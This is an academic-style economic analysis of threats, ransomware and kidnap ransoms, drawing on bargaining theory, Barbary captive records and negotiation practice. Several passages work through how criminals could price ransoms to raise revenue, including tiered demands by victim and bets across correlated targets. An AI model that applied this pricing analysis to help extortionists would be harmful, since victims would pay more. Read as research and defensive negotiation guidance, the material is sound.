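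The procedure can still affect which offer this is. Fey and Kenkel give the example of a game where both sides state demands at the same time and war follows if the demands are incompatible. This game has many equilibria. Suppose that in the even-spread example the threatener names a demand while the target names an offer, and both expect the figure to be 10. The threatener asks for 10 because no target will offer more, and every target with a loss of at least 10 offers it because the threatener will not accept less. The procedure therefore matters to targets, whose average loss is 9.5 here, compared with 37.5 when the threatener commits to a demand of 50 first.

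A threatener that could choose the procedure would choose the ultimatum or something equivalent to it. Fey and Kenkel show that this holds even if the alternatives include chance moves. In their comparison of crises with and without ultimatums, ultimatums were associated with a lower chance of war, but the association was not statistically significant. This fits their prediction of no relationship when states choose their procedures well, but many other theories could also explain it. Their model leaves out tactics that change the harm itself, such as a surprise attack.

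Fey and Ramsay allow both sides to have secrets. When each side's secret is its own cost of fighting, they find that in every equilibrium of every crisis game, a state with higher costs fights no more often than one with lower costs and ends up no better off. For threats, this means that a target with more to lose suffers the harm no more often than one with less to lose, and its total loss is at least as large. If the demand is 50, for example, a target that would lose 70 from the harm pays and loses 50, while a target that would lose 30 refuses and loses 30.

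They also show that two types of the same state can expect different payoffs if and only if there is some chance of war. If war never happens, all types must expect the same settlement, because any type could imitate the one that gets the best settlement without risking war. A threatener that never wants to carry out a threat must therefore accept what the least vulnerable type would concede. This is 40 in the two-value example and zero in the even-spread example, where the target might suffer no loss at all. No mediator or questionnaire can change this, so a threatener that hopes to get more must accept that it will sometimes carry out its threats.

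Fey and Ramsay find that peace is harder to guarantee when one side's secret also affects what the other would get from fighting, as secrets about military strength do. If both sides know the costs of war and these are low enough, no procedure with voluntary agreements can rule out war. A ransomware group that plans to sell stolen data after a refusal faces a similar difficulty, because the victims who refuse are likely to be those whose data matters least, and such data may also sell for little. The comparison is loose because both states in the war model have secrets of this kind.

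### Several targets with related losses

All these limits apply when the threatener can judge a target's loss only from that target's own behaviour. Crémer and McLean, in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (1988), showed that a seller facing several buyers with correlated values may be able to take all of their gains. A threatener with several targets could in principle do the same.

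Suppose a threatener targets two similar companies, each of which stands to lose 40 or 100. The two amounts are equally likely, but there is an 80% chance that both companies would lose the same amount. The threatener asks each company to report its loss. A company pays 20 if the other reports 40, and 120 if the other reports 100. Neither company can lower its own payment by lying, because that payment depends only on the other's report.

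A company with a loss of 100 thinks it has an 80% chance of having to pay 120 and a 20% chance of having to pay 20, so it expects to pay 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 20 = 100. A company with a loss of 40 thinks these chances are reversed, so it expects to pay 0.2 × 120 + 0.8 × 20 = 40. Each company expects to pay what it would lose from the harm, so it has no reason to stay out. The threatener collects 70 per company on average, as it would if it knew both losses, and never carries out a threat. It can eliminate the information rent because a company's loss affects what it believes about the other company, and the payments include a bet that uses this difference in beliefs.

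The companies have to accept the bet before they know how it will turn out, and then honour it. A company billed 120 would rather suffer the harm, whether its loss is 40 or 100. A seller might enforce the bet in court, but a blackmailer cannot. The blackmailer could instead take a deposit of 120 from each company and promise to return 100 if the other reports 40, but the companies would have to trust it to return most of their money. Fey and Ramsay make a related point about states, which can reject an agreement at any stage because nobody can hold them to it.

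The stakes also grow quickly as the correlation weakens. If the chance that the two losses match is 55% instead of 80%, each company has to pay 370 when the other reports 100 and receive 230 when the other reports 40. Companies that dislike risk or lack the cash would not take part. The threatener must also know the odds quite precisely, since an error that makes the bet slightly unfavourable drives some companies away.

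The scheme fails if the companies can talk to each other. They can agree to both report 40, and then each pays 20 whatever its loss. Neither has any reason to break the agreement, because a company's report never affects its own bill.

Neeman raised a different objection in *The relevance of private information in mechanism design* (2004). The scheme works only if a company's beliefs about the other company's loss differ whenever its own loss differs. If a company could have a loss of either 40 or 100, and in both cases would think it 80% likely that the other's loss is 100, then any bet on the other's report is worth the same to it in both cases. The bet therefore cannot extract more from the company in one case than in the other.

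A more modest scheme does not need the bets. The threatener can demand 40 from a company if the other reports 40, and 100 if the other reports 100. The first demand always succeeds and the second succeeds 80% of the time, so the threatener collects 60 per company on average. This is less than 70 but more than the 50 it could get by treating each company separately, and no company has to pay more than its loss. Collusion would still defeat the scheme, but the threatener could replace the reports with any other evidence that is correlated with the target's loss and outside the target's control.

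### Setting a ransom for locked files

*An economic analysis of ransomware and its welfare consequences* (Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Cartwright, 2020) applies this kind of pricing theory to criminals who infect computers indiscriminately and know little about any one victim. Once the files are locked, withholding the key costs the criminals almost nothing, so *c* in the demand formula is close to zero. The best uniform ransom depends on the share of victims willing to pay each amount, which the researchers tried to measure with a survey.

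They questioned 149 people at the University of Kent, with an average age of 24. They asked each respondent for the most they would pay to recover the files on their computer and how much compensation they would want for losing them. In half the questionnaires the payment went to a file-recovery company, and in the other half it went to the criminals. The distribution of answers was similar in both versions. People would pay an average of £103 to recover their files but wanted an average of £719 in compensation for losing them, with medians of £50 and £100.

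Hernandez-Castro and colleagues based their calculations on the compensation figures, arguing that people understate what they would pay and that the true value is probably closer to what they ask for in compensation. After smoothing the data, they put the best uniform ransom at around £950. Only about 10% of victims would pay it, but it would bring in about £99 per person attacked. More than 40% would pay a ransom of £150, but that would bring in only about £60 per person attacked. A low payment rate is therefore poor evidence that a ransomware campaign is failing.

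The estimate depends heavily on which valuation is used. If people would pay no more than they said, even a criminal who knew every victim's limit could collect only £103 per person on average, so a uniform ransom could hardly bring in £99. The estimate also depends on a few people with very high valuations, since only 17 respondents would have paid £950. Before smoothing, the most profitable ransom was £1,500. The researchers present the survey as a demonstration of the method and do not claim that the sample is representative.

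They then suppose that the criminals can tell which victims value their files at more than £500. The criminals demand £950 from these victims and £100 from everyone else. In total, 17 victims pay £16,150 at the high ransom and 57 pay £5,700 at the low one, so revenue rises by about a third. More victims recover their files, which lowers the average loss to victims by roughly £30 to £50 compared with a ransom of over £400 for the second group. The calculation assumes that the criminals never put a victim in the wrong group. Criminals who had to ask victims their group would gain nothing, since everyone would claim to be in the cheaper one. To earn the extra revenue, they need evidence such as the kinds of files on the machine, which the ransomware GandCrab used to adjust its demands.

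Hernandez-Castro and colleagues also suggest a menu in which a victim can buy back only some of the files, perhaps $100 for the documents and $300 for everything. They knew of no ransomware that did this. If half the files are worth half the total to every victim, selling half is like selling an even chance of safety, and the menu earns no more than the best single ransom. But suppose one type of victim values the documents at 40 and the photographs at nothing, while another values the documents at 40 and the photographs at 60. The criminals can charge 40 for the documents and 100 for everything. The first type buys back the documents, and the second does no worse by paying 100 than by paying 40 and losing the photographs. If both types are equally likely, the criminals collect 70 on average, which is the most that victims would pay. The rule against menus therefore applies when a single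 number describes each target's loss, but it can fail when targets care about different things.

Criminals can find a good ransom without a survey by varying the amount and tracking revenue. In one example from the 2020 study, 40% of victims pay when the ransom is $300 and 35% pay when it is $350. The higher ransom is better because it raises revenue per victim from $120 to $122.50. The earlier version, *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Stepanova, 2017), includes a case in which only 30% pay the higher amount. Revenue per victim then falls to $105, so the criminals should lower the ransom. The 2020 study found that ransoms still seemed to be set rather haphazardly, though criminals could be expected to learn.

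It also argues that people who back up their files protect others, because lower demand for the key reduces the best ransom. But the best ransom falls only if backups are more common among people with a lot to lose. If half of all targets in the even-spread example make perfect copies, regardless of how much they would otherwise lose, the best ransom stays at 50, because the same fraction of the remaining targets would pay any given amount. The threatener's expected gain still falls from 25 to 12.5, so an attack that costs 20 to prepare is no longer worth making.

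## Haggling and delay within one threat

A threatener that cannot keep to its original demand after a refusal usually earns less, because some targets will wait for a lower demand. How much less depends on how dangerous waiting is for the target and how many more demands the threatener can make.

### Two rounds

Suppose the threatener in the even-spread example can make a second demand after a refusal, but carries out the threat if the target refuses again. There is a one in ten chance that the harm happens between the two demands, for example because a hostage falls ill or dies in a rescue attempt. Both sides therefore give the second round a weight of 0.9.

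Let *x* be the largest loss among targets that refuse the first demand. After a refusal the threatener believes the loss is between 0 and *x*, so its best final demand is *x*/2. A target with a loss of exactly *x* must find paying at once and waiting equally bad. If it waits, it has a one-in-ten chance of losing *x* and otherwise pays *x*/2, so the first demand has to be

0.1*x* + 0.9(*x*/2) = 0.55*x*.

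The threatener collects this sum from targets with losses above *x*, and *x*/2 from targets with losses between *x*/2 and *x*. Its expected gain is

0.55*x*(100 − *x*)/100 + 0.9(*x*/2)(*x*/200) = 0.55*x* − 0.00325*x*²,

which is largest when *x* is 84.6. Targets with losses above 84.6 pay 46.5 at once. The next demand is 42.3, and the threatener expects to gain about 23.3, compared with 25 from a firm demand of 50.

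A target with a loss of 60 would pay a firm demand of 50. Here it refuses to pay even 46.5, because by waiting it expects to lose only 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 42.3, or about 44.1. Opening with 50 would not help the threatener, since only targets with losses above 90.9 would pay, and its expected gain would fall to 23.1. The threatener loses from haggling only because targets expect a lower demand to follow. If they wrongly took every demand as final, it could ask for 50 and then 25, and its expected gain would be 30.6.

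The threatener learns more from two demands than from one, because the answers sort targets into three groups instead of two. But if it uses what it learns from a refusal, it gives targets a reason to refuse.

The same calculation covers harm that builds up during the talks. If a tenth of the harm is certain to occur between the two demands, and there is no other risk, the cutoff, the first demand and the expected gain stay the same. The second demand falls to 38.1, because the target can then avoid only nine tenths of the original loss.

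### Unlimited rounds

*A Multistage Model of Bargaining* (Sobel and Takahashi, 1983) compares a seller who can commit to later offers with one who cannot. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation* (Wolitzky, 2024) sets out their solution for evenly spread values and an unlimited number of offers. In the threat version, the danger continues as long as the target refuses, so a target that never pays eventually suffers the harm, even if the threatener never decides to inflict it.

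Targets with more to lose pay earlier. If there is a 10% chance that the threat is carried out between a refusal and the next demand, refusing exposes a target that would lose 80 to an average loss of 8, and one that would lose 40 to an average loss of 4. So if the second target is willing to pay now, the first is too. After each refusal, the threatener can therefore rule out the largest remaining losses, while the relative likelihood of the others stays the same.

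In the solution, each demand is a fixed fraction of the largest loss still possible. If *δ* is the weight on the next round, this fraction is

√(1 − *δ*)(1 − √(1 − *δ*))/*δ*.

With a weight of 0.9, the threatener first demands 24.0, which targets with losses above 76.0 pay. It then demands 18.3, then 13.9, and so on. The table shows what happens as the danger between demands falls.

| Even-spread example | One firm demand | Two rounds, 10% danger | Unlimited rounds, 10% danger | Unlimited rounds, 1% danger | Unlimited rounds, 0.1% danger |
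|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First demand | 50 | 46.5 | 24.0 | 9.1 | 3.1 |
| Threatener's gain | 25 | 23.3 | 12.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Target suffers in harm | 12.5 | 11.6 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Information rent | 12.5 | 15.1 | 32.0 | 43.2 | 47.7 |

Secrecy saved targets a quarter of what they would have paid a fully informed threatener when the demand was firm. It saves them nearly all of that amount when the threatener can lower its demand repeatedly with little danger between demands.

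### The Coase conjecture

The economist Ronald Coase suggested in 1972 that a seller who cannot commit to future prices may have almost no monopoly power. Wolitzky illustrates this with Coase's example of the United States government selling federal land. The government has no competitors, but once it has sold to the buyers willing to pay the most, it will want to cut the price for the rest. Buyers who expect the cut will wait, so the government in effect competes with its own future sales.

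The conjecture implies that as the danger between demands shrinks, a threatener gets little more than it would from a target known to have the smallest possible loss. *Infinite-horizon models of bargaining with one-sided incomplete information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Tirole, 1985) and *Foundation of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture* (Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson, 1985) established the conjecture for general distributions of values. The second paper describes a seller facing many buyers, but under its assumptions the analysis also applies to a single buyer whose value the seller does not know.

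If the threatener can make thousands of demands before the danger adds up to much, at least one of them must draw payment from very few targets. The threatener could skip that demand and go straight to the next, receiving all later payments one round sooner. It would lose only the difference between the two demands on the few targets that would have paid the higher one. That difference is small, since otherwise nobody would pay the higher demand instead of waiting one nearly harmless round for the lower one. Skipping is therefore worthwhile unless the later payments are worth almost nothing. In equilibrium they must be worth almost nothing, and targets that know this will not pay much at the start either.

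If even the least vulnerable target has something to lose, the demands fall to that target's loss after a finite number of rounds, and almost every distribution has only one equilibrium. This holds in the two-value example. Suppose the chance of harm between demands is again one in ten. A target with a loss of 100 that expects the next demand to be 40 will pay at most 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 40 = 46 now. The threatener asks for 46 and, if refused, for 40. It expects 0.5 × 46 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 40 = 41, compared with 50 if it could commit to a demand of 100. The target with a loss of 100 pays 54 less than its loss, whereas secrecy did not reduce what it paid when the threatener could commit. Harm occurs in 5% of cases, compared with half when the threatener could commit.

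If some targets might lose nothing, as in the even-spread example, the demands never quite reach zero and the talks can go on forever. Gul and colleagues found a continuum of equilibria for an even spread. They proved that the opening price still falls towards zero in all of them if a buyer's response to a new lowest price does not depend on earlier prices.

Without that condition, the result can fail. Wolitzky describes a theorem by Ausubel and Deneckere in which everyone expects the seller to cut prices very slowly, and to lose all bargaining power after one hasty cut. The seller keeps to the slow schedule to avoid that loss. In the even-spread example, the threatener's gain can then be almost anything between 0 and 25 if the danger between demands is small enough. The slow schedule works only if some targets might lose nothing. In the two-value example, the threatener will eventually ask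 for 40 and end the talks, so reasoning backwards from that point rules out the slower schedule.

A threatener might instead rely on targets suspecting that it is firm, but this may take more than a slight suspicion. In Kim's study of sellers that may be able to commit to a price, even a seller who can commit charges the low price unless buyers think commitment sufficiently likely.

### Deadlines and harm that mounts

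A deadline restores some of the threatener's power by making its last demand final. In the two-round calculation, if there were no risk of harm before the deadline, every target would wait until then. The threatener would then demand 50 and expect 25, as much as if it had made a firm demand at the start. It would also expect 25 if a first refusal always led to harm, because there would be no second demand to wait for. Between these extremes it expects less, and it expects the least, 22.2, when the risk of harm between demands is one in three. Wolitzky notes that in models of this kind, agreement may become much more likely at the deadline.

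For a deadline to work, the threatener has to be unable or unwilling to extend it. A kidnapper who sets a deadline is tempted to give the family another day when it passes, just as one who has named a demand is tempted to accept less. A deadline he does not control, such as the date when he must leave a hideout, is more convincing.

A threatener who cannot commit to a demand also does better when harm mounts quickly, because the target suffers more by waiting. If half of the remaining harm occurs after each refusal and rounds are unlimited, the threatener in the even-spread example opens by demanding 41.4 and expects to gain 20.7, while targets suffer an average harm of 10.4. When only a tenth of the remaining harm occurs each time, the expected gain is 12.0 and the average harm is 6.0. A threatener who can destroy files automatically every hour may therefore do better than one who can only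 issue warnings, even if both would accept less after a refusal.

These calculations assume that waiting is worse for targets with more to lose. If waiting costs every target the same amount, such as a daily legal bill, those with more to lose are no more eager to settle early. The threatener then cannot use falling demands to tell targets apart, and learns nothing about the size of a target's loss from how long it took to pay.

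The conjecture can also fail when targets gain something by breaking off talks. Suppose a company whose files are locked can save a fixed sum by leaving the talks and starting to rebuild. If some companies stayed to wait for a lower demand, the threatener would never ask for less than the least vulnerable of them would pay. That company would gain nothing by waiting, so it should already have left. The same reasoning applies to any group that stays, so companies either pay the first demand or leave. Wolitzky reports the equivalent result for a seller, who charges the full monopoly price because no reluctant buyers remain to give it a reason to cut the price.

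Targets who can make offers too should do about as well as when only the threatener can, provided the threatener doesn't draw an unfavourable conclusion from their silence. When a buyer who places a low value on the good can commit to a delay before answering, as in a model by Admati and Perry, the length of the delay signals how much the buyer values the good.

### Captives in Algiers

These models predict that targets who hold out longer pay less, but the prediction is hard to test because people who negotiate for a long time may differ in other ways from those who settle quickly. Studies of wage bargaining produced weak evidence. Card found almost no relation between the length of talks and the wages agreed in Canadian contracts. McConnell found lower wages after longer American strikes, but the result depended on how she analysed the data.

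Ambrus, Chaney and Salitskiy (2018) cite both findings in *Pirates of the Mediterranean* and looked for the effect in the ransoms Spain paid to free captives in North Africa. The Barbary pirates seized people at sea and on the coasts and sold them in ports such as Algiers to slave owners, who could use their labour or sell them back. Potential buyers examined captives' bodies and belongings for signs of rank, and the Algerians rewarded captives for identifying the important ones among them.

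Families in Spain usually gave their money to one of two Catholic religious orders, which sent teams to Algiers to negotiate. This money was earmarked for a particular captive and made up about 40% of ransom funds. The rest came from alms and bequests. The slave owners could learn roughly what a certain kind of captive was worth to the rescuers, but not how much money had arrived for any one person.

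The rescuers recorded the names and home towns of every captive they could find, partly to hide which ones they wanted. Their surviving instructions were to delay and to "pretend to not be interested in the captives that they most want to rescue," because owners would often accept less later. At the end of the 16th century, one scribe recorded that the team had left behind some captives who had money earmarked for their ransom, because their prices were too high.

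The data come from notaries who travelled with 22 missions between 1575 and 1692 and recorded 4,680 ransomed captives. A typical entry, from 1667, describes Juan Antonio Sandier of Valladolid, who was 41 and had been captive for 15 months. His ransom was 160 pesos, of which 50 were earmarked and the rest came from his cathedral's alms.

Among captives ransomed on the same mission, ransoms were about 1% lower for each extra year in captivity. This comparison may miss much of the effect of delay. Time in captivity only roughly measures negotiating time, since some captives had spent years in places the missions did not visit. Owners who at first overestimated a captive's value would also have held out longer, and may still have received higher ransoms.

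Ambrus and colleagues therefore looked for delays that had nothing to do with a captive's value. They used the distance from the captive's home to the nearest of five cities: Madrid and Seville, where the negotiating teams were based, and the ports of Alicante, Cartagena and Valencia. News of a capture reached remote towns slowly, and money from families there took longer to arrive. A captive from such a town might miss a mission because the money was late, but the owner in Algiers could mistake the delay for a sign that the rescuers did not value the captive highly. Statisticians call a source of variation used in this way an instrument.

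A 1% greater distance lengthened captivity by about a day. Using only the differences in length of captivity that distance predicts, the researchers estimate that an extra year in captivity lowered the ransom by about 8%. Each extra year of age at capture lowered it by only about 1%, so they attribute most of the fall to what owners inferred from the delay rather than to the captive's aging.

### How far to trust the instrument

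The method works only if distance affected ransoms only through time in captivity. That would not hold if, for example, remote families were poorer. The researchers could check this for 876 captives whose earmarked money they had identified, and found no relation between the amount sent and the distance.

Captives from more distant towns were less likely to have earmarked money, presumably because more letters and funds went astray and more captives died before help came. So in the full sample, ransoms for captives from remote towns might have been lower because less money was available. The estimate for captives with known earmarked funds avoids this problem and is still about 8% a year, with a range of uncertainty from 3% to 14%. For the captives in this group who came from mainland Castile, the range includes zero.

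The evidence suggests that owners still drew conclusions from a refusal when they knew a captive's home was remote, though they might have expected the money to be late. The researchers expected owners to know more about the homes of people captured nearby, but distance from the bases had much the same effect on these captives' ransoms as on other ransoms. Distance from Algiers itself, which would have been easier to judge, predicted neither time in captivity nor price. Most captives also had no earmarked money, so a refusal usually did suggest that the rescuers placed a low value on the captive.

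Captivity itself may have made people less valuable by damaging their health more than ordinary ageing would, and this is harder to rule out. According to historical accounts, owners generally looked after captives they hoped to sell. The researchers also estimate that a captive's value fell by only 2% to 3% a year in captivity, but that estimate comes from their bargaining model, so it is not an independent check. Even if hardship explained part of the 8% fall, waiting would still have lowered the price, but less of the fall would be due to the owner believing that the rescuers did not care.

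Earmarked money also gives some idea of how well the rescuers kept their secret. Ransoms were about 0.5% higher for each 1% increase in earmarked money. The researchers think owners learned something about the money from the circumstances of the capture and from informers. But falling demands would produce the same pattern even if the secret had not leaked, because rescuers who value a captive highly accept an earlier and higher price.

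### Who gained from the haggling

Ambrus and colleagues then fitted a bargaining model to the prices and to the number of missions each captive had missed. In the model, the owner makes one demand on each mission, and missions arrive about three years apart on average. For an average captive, the first demand is about 65% of what the captive is typically worth to the rescuers, the third is about 50%, and the sixth is about 40%. Rescuers accept the first demand in 43% of cases. In another 31% they do not yet have the money, and in the remaining 26% they have it but choose to wait.

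The gain to be divided is the difference between a captive's worth to the rescuers and his worth to the owner. The researchers estimate that the rescuers kept 54% of it and the captors got 32%, while delay destroyed 14%. They also calculated how the shares would have changed under other ways of selling captives.

| Share of the total gain | Falling demands | Captives sold in groups of ten | One firm demand |
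|---|---|---|---|
| Captors | 32% | 43% | 45% |
| Rescuers | 54% | 47% | 36% |
| Lost | 14% | 10% | 19% |

The captors would have gained most from a firm demand, as the theory predicts, but many separate owners would have had to act together. Selling captives in groups would have helped them almost as much, because it is easier to guess the average value of ten people than the value of one. In the model, more frequent missions would also have shifted gains from the captors to the rescuers, consistent with the Coase conjecture. With years between missions, refusing a demand meant a long wait for another offer, so owners kept more power than if a new offer could follow within days.

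These shares depend on the assumption that both sides played the model's equilibrium. The model fits the observed prices and delays well, but the researchers chose its parameters to fit them. The records cover only captives who were eventually ransomed, so the 14% leaves out those who died waiting or were never bought back. It also doesn't measure the harm that years of slavery did to the captives, beyond what their rescuers were willing to pay to end it.

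### Modern kidnap negotiations

Negotiators today often make a series of rising offers while the kidnappers lower their demands. Shortland (2019), an economist who studies kidnapping, reports in *Held to ransom* that practitioners compare this to wringing a towel dry, because the kidnappers apply pressure until it brings in little extra money. In The Conversation's *Inside the ransom business*, she adds that they release the hostage when holding on costs more than they expect to gain from the next increase.

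This gives the family a reason to make each increase smaller than the last, so that its money seems to be running out. *Understanding Ransom Demands*, advice for security professionals in the trade publication Circuit Magazine, recommends doing this. It also suggests offering odd sums, which look as if the family struggled to raise them.

Suppose a family offers kidnappers $10,000, then $15,000, then $17,500, then $18,750. Each increase is half the one before, so the kidnappers can expect the next increase to be $625. If guarding the hostage until the next offer costs them $1,000, they are better off accepting $18,750, even if the family could have raised $100,000.

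A rich family can raise its offers by smaller and smaller amounts just as a poor one can, so kidnappers who know the tactic should not take it as proof of poverty. The tactic can still work if they believe the increases will keep shrinking, whatever the reason. It is more convincing than simply saying that there is no more money, because the family has to tolerate the danger to the hostage while it bargains.

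Negotiators also advise making the hostage's side appear to have little money. Shortland recommends letting a relatively poor party lead the talks, such as the hostage's family or a struggling subsidiary of the employer. Employers do not tell their staff about kidnap insurance, so a hostage cannot reveal it. Negotiators should never offer more in response to a threat of violence, because the kidnappers would then repeat the threat. They should also avoid a large early offer, which would lead kidnappers to conclude that much more is available. A quick offer can still lower the price when the other side is in a hurry. NCC Group's *Ransomware negotiation* reports discounts for victims who offered a small amount immediately instead of a larger one later.

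Professional negotiators seem to get low ransoms. Shortland reports that for many years pirates in the Niger Delta returned hostages safely within a week for about $10,000. According to The Economist's *How kidnapping insurance keeps a lid on ransom inflation*, the best negotiators can bring a ransom down to 10% of the first demand. The same article cites Shortland's estimate that a hostage's risk of death during negotiations is 9% without insurance and 2% with it.

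None of these figures isolates the effect of shrinking increases. Kidnappers may open with a figure they never expect to get, so a 90% reduction is weak evidence of the negotiator's skill. Insured hostages may also differ from uninsured ones in where and by whom they are taken, and insurance brings professional help with much more than the size of offers. According to the programme of an economics conference (SIOE, 2019), the evidence for Shortland's book consists of extensive interviews and the full transcript of one pirate negotiation. The people interviewed, who include negotiators on both sides, insurers and families, know the trade well, but their accounts cannot show what would have happened if the same family had raised its offers by equal amounts instead.

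The tactic should also work less well for a government, because few kidnappers would believe that a state had run out of money. Shortland observes that the law bars insurers from helping to pay ransoms to designated terrorists, which leaves those negotiations to officials. She blames "nervous bureaucrats" for ransoms of several million dollars. Terrorist groups may also be harder to bargain with for other reasons. Ambrus and colleagues think their results apply better to Somali pirates than to ISIS, which could use the killing of a captive as propaganda.

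## Repeated threats, and what paying or refusing reveals

Paying ends a threat, but it also shows that the target was willing to pay. A target that expects another threat has to consider how the threatener will use that knowledge, so it may refuse a demand it would otherwise have met.

### When the same threatener comes back

Economists call this the ratchet effect, after a problem in planned economies. A factory that beats its production target this year gets a higher target next year, so its manager has a reason to hold back production. In 1985, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole analysed the case of a planner who learns about a firm from its output and cannot promise to ignore that information.

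In the two-value example, the target's loss is 40 or 100 and the best single demand is 100. Suppose now that the threatener will return once, that the target could suffer the same loss again, and that both sides give the second threat a weight of 0.9. If only a target with a loss of 100 would pay the first demand, paying it reveals the loss, and the next demand is 100. Refusing makes the threatener believe that the loss is 40, and the next demand is 40. A target with a loss of 100 therefore suffers 100 now by refusing but saves 60 later, so it will pay at most

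100 − 0.9 × 60 = 46.

A target with a loss of 40 refuses a demand of 46, so the threatener still learns from the answer which type it faces, but it has to give up 54 to find out.

| Two-value example, two threats | Threatener uses what it learns | Threatener binds itself to ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| First demand | 46 | 100 |
| Second demand after a payment | 100 | 100 |
| Second demand after a refusal | 40 | 100 |
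| Threatener's gain | 86 | 95 |
| Total cost to a target with a loss of 100 | 136 | 190 |
| Total cost to a target with a loss of 40 | 76 | 76 |

The threatener would do better if it could commit to forgetting the first answer. Because it cannot, a target with a loss of 100 pays 54 less.

If the second threat counts as much as the first, the ceiling falls to 100 − 60 = 40. A target with a loss of 40 would also pay that, so the threatener can no longer tell the types apart by whether they pay. The threatener's best plan is to collect 40 from everyone the first time and demand 100 the second time.

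With three threats and a weight of 0.9, the ceiling on the first demand is 100 − 60 × (0.9 + 0.81), or −2.6, so the threatener would have to pay a target with a loss of 100 to reveal itself. But that would fail because a target with a loss of 40 could accept the money and refuse the later demands. Laffont and Tirole, who studied a regulator and a firm in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (1988), called this strategy "take the money and run". The threatener does best to demand 40, then 46, then 100. Hart and Tirole found a similar pattern in 1988 for an owner who repeatedly rents something to the same customer. If the series is long enough and the future matters enough, then until close to the end the rent stays at what the less eager type of customer would pay.

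The calculation changes if the threatener can inflict the harm only once. A blackmailer who keeps a copy of a letter can make another demand after being paid, but not after publishing it. A target who would lose 100 from publication and expects a second demand of 100 will pay at most 10 the first time, since 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 100. Only half of targets pay, so the blackmailer expects 5 from the first demand and 45 from the second, the same total of 50 he could expect from a single final demand.

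The outcome also depends on whether the same group makes both threats. Suppose a different group makes the second threat and knows how the target answered the first. A target with a loss of 100 still pays the first group at most 46. The first group gets no share of the later payment, so it prefers a certain 40 to an even chance of 46. If the first group could keep the payment secret, it could demand 100 and expect 50. Both the payer and the criminals it pays can therefore gain from confidentiality.

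### How a small doubt can protect a target

A target that expects many threateners may refuse in order to discourage later ones. Kreps and Wilson studied this in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), using a chain store that faces one potential competitor after another. The store can tolerate each new competitor or fight it with ruinously low prices, much as a target can pay or refuse.

Suppose ten threateners, one after another, can each demand 30 from a target that would lose 50 if it refused. A threat costs 15 to prepare, so the threatener gains 15 if the target pays and loses 15 if it refuses. Everyone knows these figures and sees how the earlier threats ended. The target will pay the tenth threatener, because there is nobody left to discourage. Its answer to the ninth therefore changes nothing later, so it pays the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies back to the first.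 Selten found this result in his chain-store game, where a store faces a series of competitors, and called it a paradox because most people would expect the store to fight the early ones.

Kreps and Wilson remove the paradox by adding a small probability, *p*, that the store actually prefers to fight. The equivalent of such a store here is a target that never pays, perhaps because it hates giving in more than it fears the harm. An ordinary target can then imitate this type, and the game is again solved by working backwards.

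1. The last threatener makes its threat unless it thinks the chance of a refusal is above one half. An ordinary target pays it.

2. With two threats left, refusing costs an ordinary target 20 more than paying. It is worth this much only if it keeps the last threatener away two thirds of the time, which saves 30 each time. In equilibrium, the ordinary target refuses just often enough that a refusal raises the last threatener's suspicion to one half. At that point the last threatener is indifferent, and it stays away two thirds of the time.

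3. If the suspicion starts at 1/4, this means that half of all targets refuse: all those that never pay, and a third of the ordinary ones. The threatener with two threats left is then indifferent too. So a suspicion above 1/4 keeps it away, although a suspicion of 1/2 was needed at the last threat.

4. The same step halves the threshold again with three threats left, to 1/8, and so on.

In general, let *b* be the highest chance of refusal at which a threat is still worth making. With *n* threats to come, the threatener stays away if *p* is greater than *bⁿ*. Here *b* is 1/2, so with ten threats to come the threshold is 1/1,024, and a suspicion of one in a thousand is just enough to protect the target. If a threatener came anyway, the chance that the target would refuse is about 51%, even though almost every target is ordinary.

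The protection disappears near the end. With nine threats left, the threshold is 1/512, which is more than one in a thousand, so the threatener makes the threat and an ordinary target pays about three quarters of the time. A single payment proves that the target is ordinary, and every later threatener collects. But with 100 potential threats, the first 91 would never be made.

Imitation also fails if the target is too impatient. Refusing costs 20 immediately and can save at most 30 at each later threat. By Kreps and Wilson's condition, an ordinary target pays at the first threat if it gives the next threat less than 0.4 times the weight of the present one, because even an endless future without threats would then be worth less than 20.

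Cheap threats are a more serious problem for targets. If a ransomware attack costs 1 to prepare and the demand is 100, it is worth launching even when the target has a 99% chance of refusing. When *b* is 0.99, a suspicion of one in a thousand deters attackers only if at least 688 attacks are still to come. Few companies could expect that many serious attacks.

All of this requires threateners to see how the target responded to earlier threats. If the target pays or refuses in secret, its reputation does not change. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with observing that a target may refuse even if every threatener knows it is ordinary, as long as each threatener is unsure whether the others know.

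The result depends heavily on which small doubt the theorist assumes. Kreps and Wilson suspect that a well-chosen doubt could produce almost any outcome in a long enough game, and say that game theory provides no basis for choosing one. They also assume that a refusal never makes threateners think the target more likely to pay. A real target's protection depends on whether threateners can believe that someone like it would never pay, and they can believe this more easily of a government with a law against ransoms than of a parent.

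### When the threatener also has a reputation to keep

The result is the same if one threatener has repeated chances to threaten the target, provided the target knows what the threatener wants. If the target does not know, the threatener may persist after a refusal to seem like someone who will threaten again whatever the target does. Kreps and Wilson show that the two sides then play a game of chicken. Each keeps going at a loss, hoping the other will give up first, until one does or both prove truly stubborn.

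Their formula for many small threats shows who is likely to give up at the start. With the payoffs above, if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the target never pays and the same chance that the threatener never stops, the threatener gives up immediately nine times in ten. If the chance that the threatener never stops rises to 5%, the target gives up immediately about nine times in ten. So a reputation for refusing is a much weaker defence against groups that seem to want the confrontation for its own sake.

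A kidnapper faces a related difficulty within a single kidnapping, because killing the hostage earns him nothing. Selten (1976), in *A simple game model of kidnapping*, dealt with this by supposing that a low offer may provoke the kidnapper into killing the hostage against his own interest. Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright (2019), in *To pay or not*, adapt the model to ransomware. If the demand is *D* and the victim offers *C*, the criminals destroy the files in anger with probability

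*a*(1 − *C*/*D*),

where *a* measures how aggressive the victim thinks they are. Otherwise they accept whatever the victim offers.

Suppose the criminals have no fear of arrest. When the offer is close to the demand, offering 1 more costs the victim 1 and reduces the chance of losing the files by *a*/*D*. Saving the files is worth the loss *v* minus the payment, so the victim offers the full demand as long as *a*(*v* − *D*)/*D* is at least 1. The largest demand that the victim meets in full is therefore

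*D* = *av*/(1 + *a*).

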